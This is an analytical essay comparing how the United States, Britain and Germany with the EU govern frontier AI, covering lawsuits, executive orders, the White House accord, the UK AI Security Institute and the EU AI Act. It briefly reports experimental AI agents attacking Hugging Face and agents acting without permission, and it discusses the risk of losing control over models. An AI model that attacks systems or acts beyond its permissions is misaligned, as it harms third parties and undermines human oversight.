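Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Most of their examples involve physical injury, but they also mention damage to users' critical thinking, which is harder to trace to any one conversation. They accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and so treat competitive pressure as evidence of one company's negligence.

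Two suits filed in November 2026 concerned more than harm to customers. A group of nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to Atkins's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (2026). Days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests models, citing a July incident in which the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wants money and a court order against the practices, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem facing every major laboratory, tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports.

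Both suits reflect the American reliance on courts, but they don't fit the idea that courts deal only with finished products and past injuries. The nonprofits are asking a judge to prevent a future catastrophe, which is usually a legislature's job. The attorney general can cite a past attack, but his complaint is about how OpenAI develops its models.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

Federal policy changed direction more sharply than California's. President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. In October he signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. He set the reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. The government had similarly applied existing laws to GM crops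 in 1986.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That July, his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan presented regulation mainly as an obstacle to American leadership and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain AI-related funds. It still called for government experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

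The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The industry argues that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trump then signed an order in December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered "onerous".

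None of this produced a federal law that overrides the states, but it had effects. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the broad AI law it had passed in 2024 with a weaker version that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department had sued by then, but no court had ruled.

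In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House opposed the bill, calling it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he has since defended the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches.

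By late 2026 the leading bill in the House was the FRONTIER Act, written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him.

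### The White House accord

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that he was reacting to the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

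The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent auditor would check them again. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The signatories added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

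SB 1047 would have required an outside audit, but SB 53 did not. The voluntary accord includes one as a promise that nobody can enforce directly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government has appointed no common auditor, that there is no agreed method of testing, and that the companies will meet to work out standards themselves. An auditor that a company hires, working to standards the company helped to write, is a much weaker check than a hostile lawyer with access to the company's files.

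Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December, officials met the companies to agree on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company was to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Two months after the signing, officials and companies were still setting dates for the first steps, so there was little evidence on whether the accord would make models safer.

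### Jobs and corporate power

Biden's 2023 order dealt with job loss and corporate power. He asked his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and told the Labor Department to develop principles for employers in consultation with unions and others. He also asked agencies to address the risk that a few companies would control key inputs such as chips, computing power and data. These sections led to reports, guidance and encouragement, while the order's binding legal duties concerned security. Trump revoked the whole order.

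The Action Plan kept a milder form of the concern about jobs. It promised research on AI's effects on employment and retraining for people who lost their jobs, though it predicted that AI would complement workers rather than replace them. It moved away from the concern about corporate power, calling for a review of Biden-era Federal Trade Commission investigations in case they burdened innovation.

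In California, job loss came up as an argument against regulation. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, complained that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected problems people could already see, including discrimination, deepfakes and displaced workers. But neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to address job losses. Wiener's two bills dealt with corporate power indirectly, through plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would give researchers and small companies access to machines that only large companies could otherwise afford.

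Unions objected again in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier, longer draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the draft's opponents. None of the accord's four layers deals with jobs or market power. The accord may even increase the signatories' influence, since they are among the industry's most powerful companies and will set its safety standards together.

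Americans have therefore raised both structural risks repeatedly, and a president put them in an official document, but they have rarely turned these concerns into duties that a court could enforce. That fits the expectation from biotechnology. It also fits the simpler explanation that companies resist rules that threaten their profits and more readily accept rules about biological weapons.

### What the expectations miss

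The expectation of legal accountability has held up best. Citizens, states and advocacy groups have all gone to court, and voluntary promises may also lead to lawsuits. The attorneys general already accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so a company that signs the accord and then ignores it could face a similar charge, though nobody appears to have tested this yet.

The market has also done much of the regulating, as expected from Jasanoff's account. California's SB 53 is the main exception. It falls well short of a federal licence for training powerful models, which would have contradicted that account outright, and it is the law of only one state. But many of the companies concerned are based in California, and the FRONTIER Act shows that members of both parties in Congress were ready to consider similar rules.

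The accord fits little beyond the market expectation. Jasanoff writes that Americans have been less comfortable than many Europeans with closed-door negotiations among experts, but the accord depends on a deal between a president and a few executives, and its auditors report to company boards. Americans may yet reject it for that reason. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies. The poll is weak evidence about the accord, though, because a voter may have been worried about a nearby data centre.

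Within three years, the federal government went from mandatory reporting to deregulation, and then to voluntary checks. A civic epistemology should not change that fast, so it cannot explain the direction of policy. Party and industry interests explain the revocation of Biden's order more directly, and the arrival of more dangerous models probably explains some of the later return to safety measures.

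Jasanoff has allowed for exceptions where a technology gets caught up in an old political quarrel, as stem cells did with abortion. AI does not fit that exception well, since the Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban on state laws, and the Utah bill that the White House fought came from the president's own party. Biden and Trump did both use executive orders and voluntary promises where a law might have lasted longer. This could equally reflect an American preference for leaving companies free or the difficulty of getting a bill through Congress.

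## Britain: a government institute that tests AI models

Like the United States, Britain had no national law on frontier AI by December 2026. Its government relied mainly on the AI Security Institute, a research body whose staff test the most capable models, often before companies release them. The institute cannot demand a model or stop a release. Something like this arrangement could be expected from Jasanoff's biotechnology studies, in which Britain gave expert bodies wide discretion and put off detailed legislation. But the institute's staff do not much resemble the British experts she described, and they prove their claims differently.

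### From taskforce to security institute

The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, during the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, technology secretary Donelan (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

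*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up the British industry, stayed with civil servants in the technology department. Separating testing from promotion makes sense in a country where the ministry that assured the public that beef was safe during the BSE crisis was also responsible for supporting farmers. The separation was only partial, though, because the institute belonged to the same department.

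The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the four kinds of risk that the institute first set out to evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of the systems, and loss of control. The institute was not a regulator and would not make government policy.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the year before, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a Commons committee that the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

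Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. In a written statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The government dropped bias and freedom of speech from the remit, and its announcement ruled out a focus on either. The announcement also quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, who insisted that the focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

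Politics is a more likely explanation for the change than a British preference for evidence that people can see. Britain had just refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, as had the United States, and Fortune compared Kyle's announcement with the Trump administration's warnings against being too averse to risk. A preference for visible evidence doesn't explain the change on bias, because bias can be tested in ways that people can see. For example, a tester can give a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the names and ask whom to interview, and anyone can follow the test and count the results.

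The AI Security Institute has since moved closer to the centre of government. By late 2026 it described itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

### How a test becomes a public finding

The institute needs a company's permission to evaluate its models. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let it test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that the institute had failed to get early access to some models. Wired-Gov reported that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

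The American government can also affect access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest American models. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI, announced that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The official announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said testing resumed after work with the developers and the US government.

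The institute, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, described several ways of testing a model. In a human uplift evaluation, researchers assess how much more a malicious person could do with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. In an agent evaluation, they assess how well a system can make long-term plans and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision.

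The researchers can then suggest improvements to the company's safeguards. The company decides whether to follow the advice, delay the model or release it anyway. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that nothing guarantees action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The public sees only what the institute decides to publish, such as trend reports, results for particular models, and its August 2026 report on actions that AI agents took without permission. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since detailed results could help criminals, and developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. But this secrecy means outsiders usually cannot repeat the institute's tests.

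According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete without help was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. If the best model can manage a one-hour task today, the best model a year from now could manage a task of nearly three hours at the first rate, or more than five at the second.

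In November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, made the finding part of a much broader argument in a letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees, and his office published the letter the same day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the directors believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

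IT Pro presents the cyber results as part of the research behind Burnham's warning. They are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at one kind of task under test conditions, but they do not show that AI could build its own successors without people, which was Burnham's main fear. The directors were also concerned because companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The public could read the conclusion and the admission of uncertainty, but had to trust the institute's judgement about how one led to the other.

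### Trusted experts from the AI industry

The scene at the Liaison Committee fits Jasanoff's account of Britain quite well. A prime minister asked people he trusted what they had found and repeated their judgement to MPs. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had also questioned the institute in public on 13 October. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session in which MPs heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from four AI companies, and finally from the institute and senior officials. This also fits Jasanoff's finding that British decision-makers answer mainly to Parliament and the administration.

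The institute's people are less typical of Jasanoff's British experts, who usually earn trust through long public service. Hogarth was a technology investor. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Others came from universities. The AI Safety Institute announced in a progress report from early 2024 that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its research on societal impacts. The institute then had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

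These people are credible because they understand how companies build and test models. That knowledge, like the habit of expressing danger as a doubling time, is closer to the formal analytic skill Jasanoff associates with American experts. If a career at OpenAI counted as the kind of experience the British respect, almost any expert would fit the theory.

Hiring from industry helps the institute because few lifelong civil servants could have designed these tests. But the staff may also share the companies' assumptions about which dangers are important, or go easy on firms they might want to work for again. There seems to be no public evidence that either tendency has distorted a finding. The business committee worried more about losing such people, and wanted the government to protect the institute's access to talent.

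The institute is also much weaker than the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates embryo research and can refuse a laboratory a licence, while the AI institute can only advise. The difference may come from Britain's bargaining position as much as from its habits of reasoning. The business committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction. A British minister who pushed these companies too hard might lose early access to their models. Dependence on foreign companies cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the European Union also depends on them and still passed binding rules.

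### What a model test leaves out

The institute's focus drew criticism from several directions. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out, and it recommended mandatory tests for high-risk models.

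The institute drew sharper complaints when it dropped bias from its remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now argued that adopting frontier AI in the armed forces could endanger national security because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

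When he announced the new name, Kyle had insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and some research on social effects continued. In 2025 the institute's researchers and their academic partners published experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. They found that methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Large-scale persuasion is relevant to structural risk because it could change how a democracy works even if no single conversation does much harm.

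Jobs and corporate power are harder to study by testing models. A tester can find out whether a model can do an accountant's work, but not whether employers will dismiss their accountants, how wages will change, or who will collect the profits. These outcomes depend on thousands of firms and on government policy. The British government studies them outside the institute, and published an assessment of AI's effects on the labour market in January 2026. The institute's narrow focus is therefore partly a division of labour. But if the best-known findings about AI come from the institute, ministers and journalists may come to think of AI risk as whatever its tests can detect.

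For most social harms, the government says existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. Narayan said in his April answer that this was right for the vast majority of systems. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have responsibilities for AI and that none is dedicated to it. An equality regulator can investigate an employer whose software rejects too many women, but no regulator is responsible for examining what happens when most employers buy the same software from one company.

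Narayan did raise a structural question in an October 2026 speech, reported in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He observed that other countries were developing much of the technology Britain would depend on, and called this a question of "democratic power". He argued that if the state could not control such technology, neither could the people it represents. But the measures he announced were mostly about cyber defence and would do little to reduce that dependence.

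### A promised law

Labour campaigned in 2024 on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Once in office, it told MPs it would soon consult on such rules and give the institute a basis in law, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that the planned bill would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. The government postponed the consultation, and by December 2026 no such bill had reached Parliament.

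Even the promised bill would not have addressed most social harms. In published evidence, a witness to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the government meant the bill for "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems like ChatGPT.

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, called for a much broader law. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes rules for every stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The law would sort systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones, much as the European Union does.

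The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with a machine's help. It objected that British law mostly applies once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block a dangerous one, and the committee noted that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power either.

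Ministers remained noncommittal. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to consider adding AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She said that even the incident-reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals or water companies.

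The business committee published its own proposals on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to examine a model or power to stop its release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the MPs wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The institute would supply evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks to accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

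Burnham announced no such law when he addressed the Liaison Committee twelve days later. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he offered a Cabinet committee on AI, an international agreement to negotiate in 2027, and a further £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. He also promised to pass the cyber bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres.

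The biotechnology comparison would predict this delay, but the delay is weak evidence of a national preference for discretion. Members of several parties on two parliamentary committees asked for binding rules. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The business committee's plan would also be closer than the present arrangement to the British rules on embryo research, because a regulator would enforce limits instead of relying on companies to volunteer their models for inspection.

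## Germany and the European Union: sorting AI by legal risk class

By 2026 the European Union had the kind of law that British MPs were still asking for. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do and sets duties for each class. The Act applies in every member state, so its text is weak evidence of what Germans in particular expect. Two German commissions reported before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. Their reports are better evidence, as are the requests German governments made during and after the negotiations.

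### The criticality pyramid

In July 2018 the German government set up a Data Ethics Commission and gave it a year to recommend rules for data and algorithms. Its 16 members included law professors, computer scientists, a professor of Christian media studies, the federal data protection commissioner, the president of the Federation of German Industries, the director of the main consumer federation and a European Commission official. In its October 2019 opinion, the commission treated AI as just one kind of "algorithmic system", since simpler software raises many of the same ethical and legal questions. For example, a bank can reject a loan application based on either an ordinary scoring formula or a neural network.

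The commission proposed placing every such system on a five-level pyramid according to its "criticality", or potential for harm. An assessor would estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Systems on the lowest level could do little or no harm and would need no special rules. On the second level, operators might have to publish a risk assessment or submit to later checks. Third-level systems might need official approval before use, and on the fourth level, supervisors might get a live connection to monitor systems. The commission wanted a full or partial ban on systems on the fifth level.

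The commission's idea of severity included harm to society, which it argued could go well beyond the sum of the harms to individual members. It also argued that an operator's market power could affect how severe or likely the harm was. Two identical programs for ranking news stories might therefore belong on different risk levels if a local paper ran one and a dominant platform ran the other. The commission also wanted designers to consider effects on competition, democracy and the future of work. It was describing much the same thing as "structural risk", though it did not use the term, and this is what the German programme framing of biotechnology would lead us to expect.

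The Data Ethics Commission wanted the EU to turn the five-level pyramid into a regulation, and the European Commission mentioned the scheme in its White Paper on AI in February 2020. The proposals had less effect in Germany. The federal data protection commissioner's office, the BfDI, complained that the government's data strategy included hardly any of them, though the commissioner was not a neutral judge, having sat on the Data Ethics Commission.

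Reactions outside government were mixed. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* welcomed the idea of giving journalists and researchers access to socially important systems. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, warned of overregulation in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), objecting that the commission saw potential for harm even in a drinks machine's algorithm. The example is a little unfair, because a drinks machine would presumably fall into the lowest risk level and face no special rules.

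Jasanoff describes German advisory bodies as "microcosms of the potentially interested segments of society", in a passage of *Designs on Nature* quoted in *Dealing with the epistemic-democratic tension in policy-making* (2021). The Data Ethics Commission fits this description fairly well. It included representatives of industry, consumers, data protection officials and universities, but none from the trade unions. On employees' data, the commission recommended that the government ask unions and employers to work out a common position.

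### The Bundestag's study commission

In June 2018 the German parliament, the Bundestag, created a larger body of this kind, a study commission on AI with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Parliament has used such commissions since 1969 to prepare decisions on difficult subjects, and the parliamentary groups agree on who sits on them, according to the German Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2022). The German Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists the experts under the names of the parties, so an expert's place depended on party backing as well as professional record. Parliament had also selected the climate commission of 1987, and in Jasanoff's account this made the commission's findings hard to dislodge.

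The AI commission was less united. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of its members, write that it met 94 times and that its report of about 800 pages includes 71 dissenting opinions. In the German Bundestag's (2020) official summary, the Christian Democrats dissent from the chapter on data and the Left Party from the one on business and work. Seventy-one dissents are a lot if German public reasoning depends on experts and representatives working out a joint rationale. But the commission did agree on a main text, and it printed the objections beside it so readers could see where agreement ended.

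It is also uncertain how much of this is a habit of reasoning. *Dealing with the epistemic-democratic tension in policy-making*, which examines German bodies on nuclear waste and climate policy, points out that political systems that spread power among parties, interest groups and levels of government need broad committees to get anything done. If so, the institutions may have come before the preference for consensus.

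The commission gave jobs and market power far more attention than British or American officials usually have. It worried that companies with large stores of data could become almost impossible to challenge. It wanted people rather than software to decide personnel matters, and proposed updating co-determination, the German system that gives employees' representatives a say in company decisions. Schröder, who sat on the commission for the trade unions, scored its report against 21 union demands and judged that it fully met 15. One of the 15 was that AI should create more jobs than it destroys, an aim no regulator could enforce. He marked two demands as unmet, including protection for whistleblowers, which California later put into law.

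The commission concentrated on AI that was already in use or seemed realistic within a few years, and it considered systems with near-human abilities very unlikely in the short or medium term. As a result, although it took several structural risks seriously, it did little to prepare for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had the same gap, because it sorted systems by their intended use and had no separate class for such models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations.

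### The AI Act's classes: a hiring system

Suppose a supermarket chain in Cologne buys software to help it hire cashiers. The software has several functions, and the Act treats them differently.

One function tries to infer from applicants' faces in video interviews whether they are nervous or enthusiastic. The Act has banned this since February 2025, because it prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. Other banned practices include social scoring and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

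Another function, which reads and ranks the applications, is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among the areas where AI can seriously affect people's lives, along with education, credit, policing, migration and several others. (AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices can also be high-risk, under a separate rule.) The software's maker must identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so a person can oversee it.

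The maker then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles, and enters the system in an EU database. Hiring software does not need an outside inspector's approval first. The supermarket must keep the software's logs, tell applicants and the employees' representatives that it is using the software, and assign a competent person to supervise it. A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain what part the ranking played in the decision.

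The high-risk class has an exception for minor tasks. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would usually qualify, but one that profiles applicants, for instance by predicting how reliable they are, never does.

A transparency rule requires that applicants be able to tell that the chatbot on the supermarket's careers page is a machine. The spellchecker used on the job advertisement is in the lowest risk class, which carries no specific duties.

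The classes correspond roughly to the German pyramid.

| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Closest class in the AI Act | Part of the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: little or no potential for harm; no special rules | Minimal risk: no specific duties | Spellchecker |
| Level 2: some potential for harm; disclosure or later checks | Transparency duties | Careers chatbot |
| Level 3: regular or significant potential for harm; possible approval before use | High risk: detailed requirements, with the maker often checking itself | Ranking of applications |
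| Level 4: serious potential for harm; possible live monitoring by supervisors | No separate class | None |
| Level 5: untenable potential for harm; full or partial ban | Prohibited practices | Reading emotions in interviews |

Jasanoff's account of German biotechnology would predict the Act's detailed categories and public register, both written into law before any disaster. But the Act differs from the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid in two ways. It leaves much of the checking to companies, whereas the Commission had considered official approval. It also classifies systems mainly by their intended use, which is closer to the American product framing than to the German programme framing, so a maker's market share has no effect on whether its hiring software is high-risk.

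Suppose every large retailer in Germany buys the same hiring software, and it slightly marks down people with gaps in their CVs. Those applicants could be shut out of retail work altogether, rather than losing one job at one supermarket, even if every employer followed the software's instructions and the software met every requirement. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) calls such "system effects" of introducing AI an underappreciated risk. The Act requires the software's maker to look for risks to fundamental rights, but does not clearly make anyone responsible for studying the whole labour market.

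### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The hiring software may run on a general-purpose model from another company, and that company has its own duties under the Act. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright, though fewer of these duties apply to open models. The strictest rules apply only to models with systemic risk.

The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies and products that use the model.

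"Society as a whole" is broad enough to include elections, wages or a dangerous concentration of economic power. But the first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, excludes many structural risks. If thousands of employers use cheap, mediocre software and wages fall as a result, the harm could be enormous and still not meet that condition.

Since officials cannot easily measure capabilities, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it was trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, it would fall below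 the threshold, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as those above it. Among other things, the Commission considers how many businesses and people use the model, and it presumes a high impact on the market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act therefore takes a model's economic position into account, although most attention goes to the computing threshold.

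Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Act does not specify which harms to test for or how.

### What the Code of Practice singles out

The European Commission filled in these details with a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers, governments and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

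That chapter names four risks that every signatory with a relevant model has to examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with serious cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups of people or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, tests the model, sets a limit on how much risk it will accept, and adds safeguards if the model exceeds that limit. It sends its findings to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

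Other risks to society follow a looser procedure. The company lists the risks its model might pose, considers the available evidence and decides which ones are systemic. An appendix mentions economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power among the things to consider. A company that decides its model poses no systemic risk of this kind does not have to do the full analysis. The first draft, from November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the final version moved it to these other risks.

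The legal definition remains broad, but the firm obligations under the Code focus on four dangers. They partly cover harm to democracy, because manipulation can affect elections. They don't include job losses or corporate power, and as in Britain, testing a model reveals little about either. Under the Code, a developer is also supposed to judge whether its own success is concentrating too much power, and few companies are likely to conclude that it is.

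Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues made a related criticism of the international initiatives of 2023, such as the British safety summit. They argued that discussion of unforeseen capabilities and safety tests had crowded out questions about who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who benefits from it. The Code goes further than those initiatives by supporting binding duties, but most of that imbalance remains.

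A reasonable defence of the narrow list is that the EU has other laws for some of these problems. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat rivals and customers, and the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess risks to elections. The latter also calls these "systemic risks", but with a different legal meaning. An AI company with great market power could still avoid both laws if its services did not fit their categories.

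### Delays in Brussels and pressure from Berlin

The duties for hiring software and other high-risk uses in the listed areas were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The package also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The supermarket in Cologne can therefore use its ranking software for another sixteen months before the high-risk rules apply, although it must still follow existing laws on discrimination and data protection.

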